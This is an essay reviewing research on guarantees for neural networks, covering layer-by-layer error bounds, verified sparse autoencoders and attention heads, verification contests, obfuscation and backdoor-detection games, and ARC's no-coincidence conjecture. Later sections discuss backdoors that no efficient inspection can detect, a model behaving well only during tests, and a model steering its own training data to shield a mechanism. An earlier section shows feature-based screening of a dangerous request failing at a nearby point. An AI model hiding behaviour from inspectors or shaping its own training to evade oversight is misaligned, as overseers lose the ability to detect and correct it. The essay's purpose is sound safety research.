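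No one claims in these replies that full understanding would provide a guarantee, and a reader of Gao's essay explained why it might not. No one could hold all the details of a large model in mind, so the goal would have to be being able to answer any specific question about it, given enough time. But a perfect answer to even one question requires an argument that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which is as hard as understanding the whole model. The reader once hoped that heuristic arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of backup components and heads that work against the rest of a circuit. Gao says that fully understanding neural networks "might not even be possible" and defends the attempt as uncertain but very valuable if it succeeds.

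## Does the unexplained part stay small enough as networks grow?

Gao and Nanda's team disagree partly about scale. A bigger network has more computation to explain, and it usually has more layers, each of which can amplify errors from earlier ones. An explanation can therefore be accurate on average at every layer and still give no useful bound on the error of the whole network.

### How an error grows from layer to layer

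A replacement network is a more readable model that researchers train to stand in for part of the original. It reproduces the original's activations only approximately. Let a be the real activations at some layer, r the replacement's version of them, and f the computation that the next layer performs. The real network then has f(a) at the next layer, and the replacement has some r′. *Interactions between crosscoder features* limits the distance between them by considering f(r), which is what the real layer would compute if it received the replacement's version:

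‖f(a) − r′‖ ≤ ‖f(a) − f(r)‖ + ‖f(r) − r′‖

The first term on the right is the old error after the layer has acted on it. If the layer never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of K, this term is at most K times the old error. K is called the layer's Lipschitz constant. The last term is a fresh error, which the replacement makes at this layer. So

new error ≤ K × old error + fresh error

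Suppose K is 2, the fresh error is 0.01 at every layer, and the replacement starts out exact. The limit is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. After twelve layers it is 0.01 × (2¹² − 1), or about 41. The result depends far more on K than on the quality of the explanation:

| K | Limit after 12 layers | Limit after 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
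| 1.1 | 0.21 | about 1,400 |
| 2 | 41 | about 10²⁸ |

When K is 2, researchers who halve the fresh error in every layer can add about one more layer without raising the limit. Keeping the twelve-layer limit below 1 would require a fresh error of about 0.00024, some 40 times smaller than in the example.

Real errors probably grow much more slowly. K describes the direction in which a layer stretches distances most, and an actual error is unlikely to point that way at every layer. A proof still has to allow for an error that does, just as it had to allow for noise adding up in the networks that pick the largest number.

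Developers could try to train networks with a small K. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that this isn't worthwhile for transformers, because the training lowers accuracy and the certificates cover only tiny changes to the input. The design of transformers also makes a small K harder to guarantee, because each block adds its output to its input. The simplest upper bound on K is therefore 1 plus the largest factor by which the added part can stretch a distance, and this total is always more than 1.

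### Turning a crosscoder into a proof

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one layer as a sum of a few features, chosen from a long list. Each feature is a pattern of activity that people can often describe with a phrase such as "names of animals". A crosscoder does the same for many layers at once, using a single set of feature strengths. If the "animal" feature has a strength of 3 on some input, it contributes its pattern for each layer, multiplied by 3. A crosscoder therefore implies how each layer should transform the previous layer's activations, and a program can measure how far the real layer departs from that.

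This could remove the need to write compact proofs by hand. Once someone has a procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof, it should work for any model that has a crosscoder. The program starts from the feature strengths for an input, applies the error recursion layer by layer, and adds the distance between the crosscoder's final activations and the correct answer. The sum is an upper limit on the model's loss for that input.

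Most of the difficulty comes from the fresh error. A program needs little computation to work out what a layer does to each feature separately, but features also interact. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives +3 from one feature and −2 from another. Separately, these inputs produce outputs of 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but together they produce 1. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so the proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the others as error.

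The main experiments used a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple English stories. With an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied on average 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Penalising interactions during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 80% but increased the reconstruction error by about 20%. With a milder penalty, the strongest feature alone preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance in one layer, compared with 10% for the ordinary crosscoder.

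The bounds were useful within a single MLP layer. They would be vacuous for the whole model, even though it has only four blocks. The method also does not fully handle attention or normalisation, the step that rescales activations between layers.

The experiments give mixed evidence about growth. The trade-off between fewer interactions and a larger reconstruction error looked much the same in models whose sizes spanned three orders of magnitude, so interactions may not get worse as models get bigger. But the reconstructions got worse with depth, with fidelity falling from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. A fidelity of 1 means that the model predicts text as well with the reconstruction as without it, and 0 means that it does as badly as with the activations deleted. The crosscoder had only 1,536 features, so a larger one might do better.

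### How far a replacement can depart from GPT-2

A proof about the whole model may be too ambitious for now. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) ask instead how much a replacement network can differ from a language model at one layer, for any input close to a given sentence. They study sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP layer and approximates its output.

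To define "close", they take a sentence and a target word, and replace earlier words with synonyms or have a language model rephrase the sentence. They record the target word's activations in every version and draw the smallest box that contains them all. A verifier then looks for the smallest δ for which it can prove that

|original − replacement| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for every point in the box

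They also search the box for points where the two differ as much as possible. The true worst case is at least the largest difference they find and at most the verified δ.

In GPT-2, the worst-case error of an early layer's autoencoder was typically below 1, similar to how much the model's own activations moved when the wording changed. In later layers, the error grew so large that Ladner and Althoff doubted the features could still support a meaningful interpretation. The lower bounds on the error rose along with the upper bounds, so a loose verifier can't fully explain the growth. The error also grew with depth in the other four models they tested.

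Size was less of an obstacle. Ladner and Althoff ran their experiments on a laptop, taking a median of about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer. They also verified an autoencoder with 131,072 features that other researchers had trained for a Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters. When one word changed to a synonym, the autoencoder's worst error at an early layer was typically between 0.06 and 0.23.

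They then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the whole range of errors possible within the box. This cut the verified gap by about 90% and the average number of active features from 74 to 14, but the autoencoder became slightly worse at reconstructing the unaltered sentences. In a further experiment, the same training also kept the gap small in GPT-2's later layers. The error may therefore grow with depth partly because of how people usually train replacement networks.

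The benefit depends on the size of the neighbourhood. In another test, Ladner and Althoff used boxes of fixed size and trained an autoencoder for each. The table gives the median verified gap:

| Distance from the centre of the box to each side | Ordinary autoencoder | After the new training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |

The training made matters worse in the smallest box and helped most in the largest.

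The interpretation can be unstable even when the numerical gap is small. Of the 20 strongest features for a sentence, the verifier could prove that only two or three would stay among the strongest 20 throughout the box. For the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online," four of the eight strongest features in Gemma 2 2B relate to biology. Ladner and Althoff found a point in the surrounding box where all four had dropped out of the top eight. An inspector who relied on those features to block dangerous requests might let this one through.

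However, that point is a set of activations, and there may be no actual sentence that produces it. A box around a few paraphrases contains many combinations of values that the model may never reach. GPT-2 itself is also unstable. It changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases when one word in the input was swapped for a synonym, and a faithful replacement for the model would have to reflect that instability.

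Ladner and Althoff hope to join their layer-by-layer results into a proof about a whole model. They would verify each block on its own box and then show that every output of one block falls inside the next block's box. This avoids multiplying errors from the first layer to the last, but a block that stretches its inputs needs a larger box after it, and the verified gap grows with the box. At GPT-2's layer 6, the boxes they used are about five times too small.

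They also warn that a faithful replacement can be incomplete, because it may lack a feature for something unsafe that the model can represent. They suggest that a large gap that persists despite training is a sign of too few features in the replacement. If so, the verified gap could show that something is missing, but not what it is. A feature that stays inactive throughout the box would still go undetected.

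### Certifying where attention heads look

Attention heads are usually easier to read than MLP layers because researchers can see which tokens each head draws on, though they normally check this only on individual prompts. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to prove that a head will keep attending most to the same token when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly.

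Zhang and colleagues apply this to two heads in GPT-2's name circuit that detect repeated names. One head attended most to the expected token on all 60 prompts, and the other did so on 36. Under changes of up to 0.0005, they could certify the first head on all 60 prompts but the second on only one. An inspector who looked only at unaltered prompts would have missed most of that difference.

The certificates weaken after the first layer. The table compares the share of cases that Zhang and colleagues could certify with the share in which their attacks failed to redirect the head. The true share of stable cases lies between the two.

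| Network and layer | Largest change | Certified | Survived attack | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters), first | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 seconds |
| GPT-2, second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 seconds |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million), second | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 45 minutes |

The difference between the two shares grows from 2.5 percentage points to 30 in the second layer, and to 50 in the larger model, even though the changes there are half the size. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a time-saving shortcut. They track only 128 of the thousands of directions in which the input can vary and treat the rest as error. With more computation, they could track more directions.

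The results beyond the first layer are also weaker than proofs, because they rely on an estimate of the error from treating the earlier layers as linear. Zhang and colleagues sample this error and multiply the result by a safety factor of up to 2. They also prove a limit on the error, but it is looser. Their attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests, which supports the estimate.

The neighbourhoods only allow changes of 0.001 to 0.002, or 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so these certificates don't cover replacing even one word.

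### How much of a large model the explanations cover

For larger models, researchers have measured average coverage but have not established bounds. Anthropic's attribution graphs are the best-known attempt to trace how a commercial language model produces an answer. Researchers replace the model's MLP layers with a transcoder that spans several layers. Then, for one prompt, they graph how the active features influence one another and the output.

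The replacement doesn't reproduce the model exactly, so the researchers add error nodes to the graph. Each error node contains the difference between what a layer of the model computed on a given prompt and what the replacement computed. With these corrections, the graph's output matches the model's exactly, and the unexplained part appears as nodes without descriptions. But the corrections apply only to that prompt. The error nodes have different values on other prompts, and nothing limits how large they can be.

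*Circuit Tracing* (2025) reported that without the corrections, Anthropic's replacement model chose the same next token as the original model in about half of cases. A companion paper reported that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight, by their own judgement, for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Even for those prompts, the researchers simplified the graphs heavily before interpreting them.

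Sparse autoencoders leave a similar remainder. In 2024, a team at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When the researchers replaced the activations at a single layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, from the same year, left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

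These percentages can't be compared directly with one another or with the crosscoder's fidelity, because each measures something different. They also don't show whether the unexplained part stays small as networks grow. Researchers can usually reduce the average error by training a larger autoencoder, but the average can be low even if the autoencoder misses a rare mechanism. A guarantee requires a limit on the effects of the remaining error, and no one has published such a limit for an entire language model of this size.

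### Building networks that are easier to check

Another response is to change the network rather than wait for better explanations. Somani (2026) did this in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* with a model the size of GPT-2. The task was to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it.

Somani first tried to find a small circuit in the trained network and verify it as it was. The circuits repeatedly worked on every prompt used to find them and then failed on a few new ones. One with 17 connections got 511 out of 512 new prompts right. So Somani rebuilt part of the network:

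1. Somani trained a version of GPT-2 with simpler attention and activation functions, then removed its normalisation steps with further training.
2. Two attention heads gave way to short programs that select tokens by explicit rules.
3. Somani adjusted only the weights attached to those programs, and froze the rest of the network so that it couldn't learn a new way around them.
4. A new search then found a circuit with just three connections. It runs from the input through one MLP layer and one of the programs to the output.

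A verifier proved that this circuit chooses the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that each connection is necessary for some of them. It also proved that the answer stays the same if every number in the circuit's final activations shifts by up to 0.01. The whole check took 67 seconds. The alterations did little harm to the model's general ability to predict text.

The proof adds most where it covers the infinitely many small shifts in the activations, since anybody can run a network on 1,280 prompts. Somani makes no claim about other prompts, and the solver found an input outside the list on which the circuit fails. The circuit is also incomplete. When Somani removed both of the original heads from the unmodified network, the network still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts by some other route. Freezing prevented training from creating a new route but left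 the existing one in place.

The results were worse on a second task, in which the model had to close a square or curly bracket with the matching type. This requires the same basic method as the first task. Small circuits also failed on new prompts, and the search found one that was right on all 512 only when it kept 340 connections and all 144 attention heads. The two tasks are almost equally simple, so Somani concludes that the difference comes from how the network happened to spread the two behaviours across its parts. Nobody could have predicted from the task alone whether a small circuit existed. Somani has not yet tried the rebuilding method on brackets.

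OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, the models with few connections that Gao cites, apply the idea from the start of training. Developers force almost all the weights to be zero, so the network can't easily spread a computation across many weights. The transformers' circuit for closing quotations resembles Somani's. An early MLP layer detects the quotation mark, and a later attention head copies its type.

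A researcher can misdescribe even a readable circuit. Somani took two circuits derived from OpenAI's work and wrote a short program describing each one. Both programs agreed with their circuits on every example in the data. Somani then trained small networks to imitate the circuits and used a solver to compare the programs with these networks on all inputs up to a fixed size. The bracket program matched its network on all of these inputs, but the quotation program failed on a three-token input consisting of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark.

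The main uncertainty is whether sparse training works for large models. In 2025, Gao and colleagues found that larger sparse models offered a better trade-off between ability and readability, but they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. If that limit holds, developers will have to give up some capability to get a model they can check.

### The largest networks that verifiers can handle

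General verifiers, unlike compact proofs, don't need an explanation of the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest network in the field's annual contest was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and that the winning program settled at least some of the questions about it.

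The questions about VGG-16 concern only small changes to particular images, and some allow only one pixel to change. Transformers are much harder to verify. The contest's standard transformer test used two image classifiers with only about 70,000 parameters each, and the people who proposed it had deliberately reduced the number of layers and attention heads. No pixel could change by more than 1/255 of its range. In the contest's language test, safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, but the proof covers only a separate classifier with about 4,000 parameters, which reads a version of that list reduced to 30 numbers.

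Within these limits the verifiers do well. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the contest. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its creators wrote it in two months with help from Anthropic's coding agent, so better tools may arrive quickly. But eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

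Larger networks can be harder to verify, even when developers have trained them to be easy to verify. Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on six such image classifiers, allowing 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions, and it ran out of time on about 5% of them. Widening the network increased the share of unanswered questions from 6.6% to 14.3% on one task but made no difference on another.

A network with 100 billion weights would be about 700 times larger than VGG-16, and far harder to verify per weight if it were a transformer. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) observes that guarantees for full-size language models therefore now cover other things. Some cover a filter placed around the model, and others cover average behaviour on a chosen distribution of prompts or the actions a monitor records. None of these guarantees bounds the transformer's own worst-case output.

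### What would settle the question

The disagreement would narrow considerably if researchers could automatically compute a useful bound for one whole language model, and then for larger ones. They could start with the four-block story-writing model and move on to the GPT-2 family, whose four versions have 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers but otherwise share nearly the same design. Researchers could train replacement networks for every layer with Ladner and Althoff's penalty, join the verified layers together, and measure how the total error changes with depth.

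If the total unexplained part grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, better explanations could offset the growth in larger models, and the case for compact proofs would be far stronger. If each layer multiplied it, ARC would be right that worst-case proofs can't scale to large networks, and any guarantee would have to come from heuristic estimates. Error growth is also a problem for ARC's estimates, since errors build up with depth in cumulant propagation and sampling still outperforms it on deep random networks.

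For a negative answer, the lower limits matter more than the upper ones, because a high upper limit may only mean that the verifier is weak. But if attacks keep finding large errors in deep layers, even after researchers have trained the replacements to avoid them, a better verifier cannot remove those errors. The experiment would also have to report how well each altered model still predicts text.

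## Can structure be hidden from someone who reads the weights?

Noise and depth can weaken an inspection's guarantee. There may also be structure that no practical method can recover from the finished weights, either because someone hid it or because training tangled it too badly. Cryptographers have studied a general version of this problem since 2001, and their results limit what any efficient inspection can guarantee.

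### What obfuscation hides

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that people can still run it but can't see how it works. Software companies have long shuffled the logic of their products to stop customers from modifying them. But people regularly undo this, according to *Obfuscation* (2026), an introduction to the subject. Cryptographers want a version with a proof of security.

Ideally, reading the rewritten program would reveal nothing that you couldn't learn by running it on inputs of your choice. A 2001 result showed that this is impossible in general, because code always gives away something extra. For instance, you can run a program on its own code, which someone who only sees answers can't do. Researchers therefore settled for a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It applies to two programs of equal size that give the same output on every input. An obfuscator rewrites one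 of them, and no efficient algorithm that reads the result can tell which of the two it was. ("Efficient" again means that the running time grows as a polynomial.)

For example, two programs might give the same sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, one by adding them in a loop and the other by calculating n(n + 1)/2. An inspector who could efficiently list the mechanisms in any program would find a loop in one obfuscated program and a formula in the other, which would break the obfuscation. So if someone could obfuscate a network's weights in this way, no efficient inspection of the finished weights could be complete.

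Hidden behaviour is more worrying than a hidden method. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain behaviour that no efficient inspection of the finished model can detect (cited in Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*).

Hidden structure could make a list of mechanisms incomplete or a heuristic estimate wrong without any visible sign. The bound from a compact proof would probably become too loose to be useful, but it would still be true.

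### The cryptographic assumptions

In 2021, cryptographers built an indistinguishability obfuscator whose security follows from well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard, but it exists only on paper. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) estimates that the mainstream methods would take longer to run than the lifetime of the universe. A newer candidate, diamond iO, is much faster but still infeasible, and it relies on less-tested assumptions.

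Some cryptography relies on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, and in November 2026 Anthropic published a new attack on certain lattice problems. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that structured lattices, unlike unstructured ones, have extra algebraic properties that make systems faster. The attack exploits that structure and needs a quantum computer. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that two structured problems, RingLWE and ModuleLWE, no longer count as hard for quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and none that runs on ordinary computers. The panel also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run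 on ordinary computers, which use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and are only slightly faster than exponential.

None of these assessments discusses obfuscation, so they don't show that the results weaken it. Cryptographers would need to reassess any obfuscator that relied on structured lattices. But the theorems about hidden behaviour require only that some secure obfuscator exists, and breaking one design wouldn't rule out the others. ARC reports that most cryptographers believe secure obfuscation is possible.

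### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues ask when a defender can catch a backdoor, which is a change that makes a program misbehave on a particular input, the trigger. They study functions that answer yes or no, and define a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs, D, and an ordinary function, f, from an agreed class.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x*.
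3. The attacker chooses a second function, f*, from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but it may disagree on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger. The defender gets a full description of the function and has to say which case it is.

The attacker knows the defender's strategy in advance. A class is defendable if some strategy still wins almost every time.

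The defender's task is easier than a full inspection, because the defender is given the suspicious input instead of having to search for it. One reason for giving the defender the input is Goldwasser and colleagues' result that the search can be hopeless. A developer could use such a defence to check each input as it arrives.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker must choose f before seeing it. Otherwise the attacker could remove a backdoor instead of adding one. Suppose every function in the class returns yes on exactly one input. An attacker who already knew x* could choose an f that returns yes only on x* and an f* that returns yes only on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a function that returns yes on one random input, and a random input on which it returns no, so no strategy could do better than guessing.

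### Defence with unlimited computing time

If the defender has unlimited time, the best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no.

In the winning strategy, the defender runs the suspicious function on a random sample of inputs and learns from the outputs to predict what an ordinary function would return on the suspicious input. A small enough sample will probably miss every input on which f and f* disagree, so the prediction reflects f even if the defender was given f*. The defender repeats this with new samples and reports a backdoor if most predictions contradict the function's actual output.

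A network with 100 billion 16-bit weights can represent at most 2 to the power of 1.6 trillion functions, so its VC dimension can't exceed 1.6 trillion. With the constants from Christiano and colleagues' proof, the defender could win with 99% probability against any backdoor that changes no more than about one answer in 2.4 × 10¹⁵. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game, because a function that is normal everywhere except at one random point is very unusual among the functions the network can represent.

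This strategy takes exponential time, so no one can carry it out on a large network. It still shows that the defender has enough information to catch a sufficiently rare backdoor, and that the obstacle is computation.

### Defence with limited computing time

For a defender who has to finish in polynomial time, the answer depends on the class of functions:

| Class | Can an efficient defender win? |
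|---|---|
| Any class that an algorithm can efficiently learn from random examples | Yes |
| Decision trees of polynomial size, with uniformly random inputs | Yes, in about the time it takes to run the tree once |
| Circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth | Unknown |
| All circuits of polynomial size | No, if one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exist |

The first result uses the same voting strategy with a faster learning algorithm. Its converse is false, since Christiano and colleagues construct a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn. The class consists of random functions. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f. They admit this example is contrived.

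Decision trees are a more natural example, and the defence for them comes closest to interpretability. A decision tree asks about one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A leaf that is k questions deep applies to 1 in 2ᵏ random inputs. Suppose the trees have up to 1,000 leaves, and f* may change at most one answer in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion). The trigger reaches one leaf in f and another in f*, and the two trees disagree about every input that reaches both of those leaves. To keep such inputs rare enough, the depths of the two leaves must add up to at least 40. A random input has at most a 1,000/2²⁰ chance, or about 0.1%, of reaching a leaf 20 or more questions deep in f, so the leaf in f* must almost always be deeper than 20. The defender only has to check how deep the input goes and raise the alarm at 20 or more.

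Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because the defender looks at how the tree reached its answer and never runs it on any other input. They have few other examples, and the obvious extension to logical formulas, checking whether each gate receives an unusual combination of values, fails. They describe a formula that gives a different answer from the original on a single input, even though every gate receives every combination at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that almost never switches on, so a defender may have to find the right form before reading it.

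The last row of the table matters most for neural networks. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist. If both one-way functions and efficient obfuscators exist, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss against every circuit of polynomial size, even with the complete circuit and the trigger. A neural network can reproduce any such circuit with roughly one neuron per gate, so under the same assumptions, no efficient inspection can be complete for all networks.

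Like NP-hardness, this is a worst-case result, and a narrower class of networks might still be defendable.

### Striking properties and their reasons

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) programme depends on the more hopeful no-coincidence principle. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed the general form, which says that whenever an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives the example of Chebyshev's bias, in which primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, although the known proof assumes strengthened forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

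The principle doesn't apply to every unlikely event. Hilton points out that if it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility, there are about 1,000 possibilities of that kind. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true for no reason. An explanation would be needed only if many more than ten were true.

ARC turned the principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never map two different inputs to the same output. Take a circuit C that receives 3n bits and returns 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that whenever the input ends in n zeros, the output does not. The conjecture claims that there is a polynomial-time program V, which reads a circuit and a piece of advice, such that:

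- for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept; and
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The property is extraordinarily unlikely to arise by chance. With n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and each has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that does too, so we would expect about a million such cases. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle of its inputs, the chance of none at all would be about 10 to the power of −455,000. ARC's suggested way of building random circuits allows fewer than 10 to the power of 70,000 circuits of this size, so chance alone shouldn't produce one with the property. Yet some circuits do have it. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns any input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has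 some such structure, which can be identified with a short piece of advice.

Two earlier versions failed. The first was about ordinary circuits that always output 1, but many random circuits do this anyway, and V could have ignored the advice and checked a few random inputs. The second was about circuits that never output a string of zeros. Checking a few random inputs no longer worked, but ordinary random circuits still didn't behave randomly enough for the property to be surprising.

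### A weaker claim than one about all circuits

If V had to reject every circuit without the property, instead of 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which few computer scientists believe. Every circuit with the property would then have a short, reliable proof that it does. The 99% version allows V to wrongly accept some unusual circuits.

V has to accept some circuits that lack property P. A circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n has about a 37% chance of having P. If nothing in the structure of such circuits settles whether they have P, V can't tell which ones do. Since V must accept every circuit that has P, it will also accept many that don't. Acceptance therefore shows only that P is plausible given the circuit's structure, so a guarantee based on V would be weaker than a proof.

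The conjecture is also compatible with obfuscation, because it requires only that good advice exists. Suppose somebody obfuscates a circuit that has property P for a simple reason. The advice could consist of the original circuit, the reason, and the obfuscator's random numbers. V could then repeat the obfuscation and check that it produces the same circuit. An inspector who has only the finished circuit may have no efficient way to find that advice.

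ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and published it in February 2025. The forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* says that ARC's belief in the conjecture is "at least partly load-bearing" for the whole agenda, but that ARC had not worked on it directly for a while. No proof or refutation seems to have appeared since. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, with one further assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. A reader of the original proposal has sketched a version for transformers, where the surprising fact would be how well they predict text, but this is not yet an established result about networks.

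Some evidence supports this. Neyman reports that in ARC's experiments with small reversible circuits, the circuits with the property had very obvious structure. *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* (2024) proves that random reversible circuits can't be shortened by more than a polynomial factor, which fits the idea that most of them have no structure to point out. Neither result is much evidence about large, trained circuits.

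ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. If the conjecture is false, a refutation might show that every V misses some circuit, without identifying which. ARC says a refutation might lead it to give up its belief that networks are explainable in this sense and change direction.

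### Networks that nobody tried to obfuscate

One objection to the theorems is that they assume an adversary. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for being unreadable, and Christiano and colleagues agree that it is unlikely to produce the obfuscated programs in their proof. Those programs would also take longer than the lifetime of the universe to finish, so they can't be part of a chatbot that answers in seconds.

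A network can also be hard to inspect without cryptographic protection. Christiano and colleagues find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated informally, meaning that its structure is too tangled for current methods. ARC's 432-weight network may be an example. Nobody tried to hide anything in it, but ARC still can't explain it well enough to match sampling.

This reply requires no extra computation, but any guarantee based on it must assume that nobody tampered with the weights and that training produced no important structure that an inspector can't find. The first assumption is reasonable for a developer who controlled the whole training run, but much less so for a company that downloads someone else's model. The second is hard to test. An inspector could refuse to approve any network that looks unreadable, but at present that would exclude every large language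 model.

### Recording structure as it forms

ARC accepts that inspecting finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. It proposes instead to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it appears in the weights. In the backdoor game, the defender could easily detect the trigger if it knew one secret value that the attacker had used. Likewise, someone who knows the original program and the obfuscator's random numbers doesn't have to break the obfuscation. A training record might provide similar information.

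ARC plans to add whatever the model learns to the estimator's advice. Suppose a model discovers that a new chemical makes refrigerators more efficient but destroys the ozone layer, and then recommends it. An overseer who doesn't know about the damage would see a good recommendation. An estimator that acquired the same fact at the same time could count the recommendation as harmful. ARC thinks it would be infeasible to extract all such facts from a finished model, but probably feasible to extract them during training.

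This approach assumes that structure forms gradually enough for an algorithm to recognise it, and that the algorithm records the right things. Some of what a network learns has no deeper explanation. A language model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" because its training text did, and the algorithm can record this without explaining it further. But it could also record, without further explanation, that the model behaves well whenever it is asked to, and so miss a mechanism that makes it behave well only during tests. The algorithm also has limited space, so it may leave out a mechanism that barely affects performance in training. ARC has not demonstrated a rule for deciding what needs further explanation.

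This would take about as much computation as training itself, as in "train and explain". Storage would also be a problem, because one snapshot of 100 billion 16-bit weights takes up 200 gigabytes, and keeping one for each of 500,000 training steps would require 100 petabytes. The explaining algorithm would therefore have to run alongside training, or engineers would have to be able to repeat the run exactly.

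### When the record is missing or the model has shaped it

The remedy doesn't work without a training record. An inspector who receives only the weights is in the same position as the defender in the backdoor game. A company that adapts a downloaded model can record its own changes, but this partial record doesn't cover anything already hidden in the original.

A false record may be worse than none. ARC's estimator doesn't check the advice it is given, so anyone using it would have to trust whoever kept the record and the software that produced it. A developer could reduce this risk by having someone else repeat parts of the training run, though this would cost more.

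A model that influences its own training is a harder case, because an accurate record of every training step might still omit the computation used to choose those steps. Models now write training data and code, so a model could influence which examples it learns from to protect a mechanism. The Alignment Research Center's estimate of the computation needed is reasonable if training alone created the structure, but much less reasonable if a model or an attacker did a large calculation elsewhere and brought in only the result.

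ARC's treatment of data has a similar gap. ARC is willing to learn about the model's inputs by sampling, because the world that produces them has not been optimised to fool anyone. It makes an exception for poisoned data, which could also cover data that the model itself has chosen or written. To close the gap, developers would have to record how the data came about too, or keep the model out of decisions about its own training.

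### Evidence that could decide the matter

A theoretical answer would need a class of functions that resembles trained networks more closely than the class of all circuits does. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defender can win for circuits of logarithmic depth. They also propose versions of the game in which the defender learns something about how the function was produced. A proof that this information makes efficient defence possible would be the best support for watching training. ARC would lose its main answer to obfuscation if someone proved that even a complete record of how the function was produced makes no difference.

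An experiment could compare inspectors who have only the finished weights with inspectors who also have the full training record. Both groups would examine the same networks, without knowing which ones contain a hidden mechanism that the researchers already know about. If the record made no difference to how many mechanisms they found, there would be little reason to keep it. If it helped a great deal, the researchers could remove parts of the record, or let the model choose some of its own training data, and measure how quickly the advantage disappears. ARC would also have to build an explaining algorithm that works on at least one fully trained network, because otherwise the experiment would test only the skill of human readers.

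## Which inputs and which failures could a guarantee cover?

Even if a bound stayed tight in deep networks and missed no structure, it would cover only the inputs and the property in its statement. Both are hard to specify for a language model, because no simple formula describes the text that users and attackers send, and nobody has formally defined most of the harms that people worry about.

### Rare failures at a billion queries a day

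If a service answers a billion queries a day, a guaranteed failure rate of at most one in a million still allows a thousand failures a day. To keep the chance of any failure in a year at about 1%, the failure rate would have to be below 3 in 100 trillion. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 110 trillion tests without a failure to support that figure, and the service would take about 300 years to receive that many queries.

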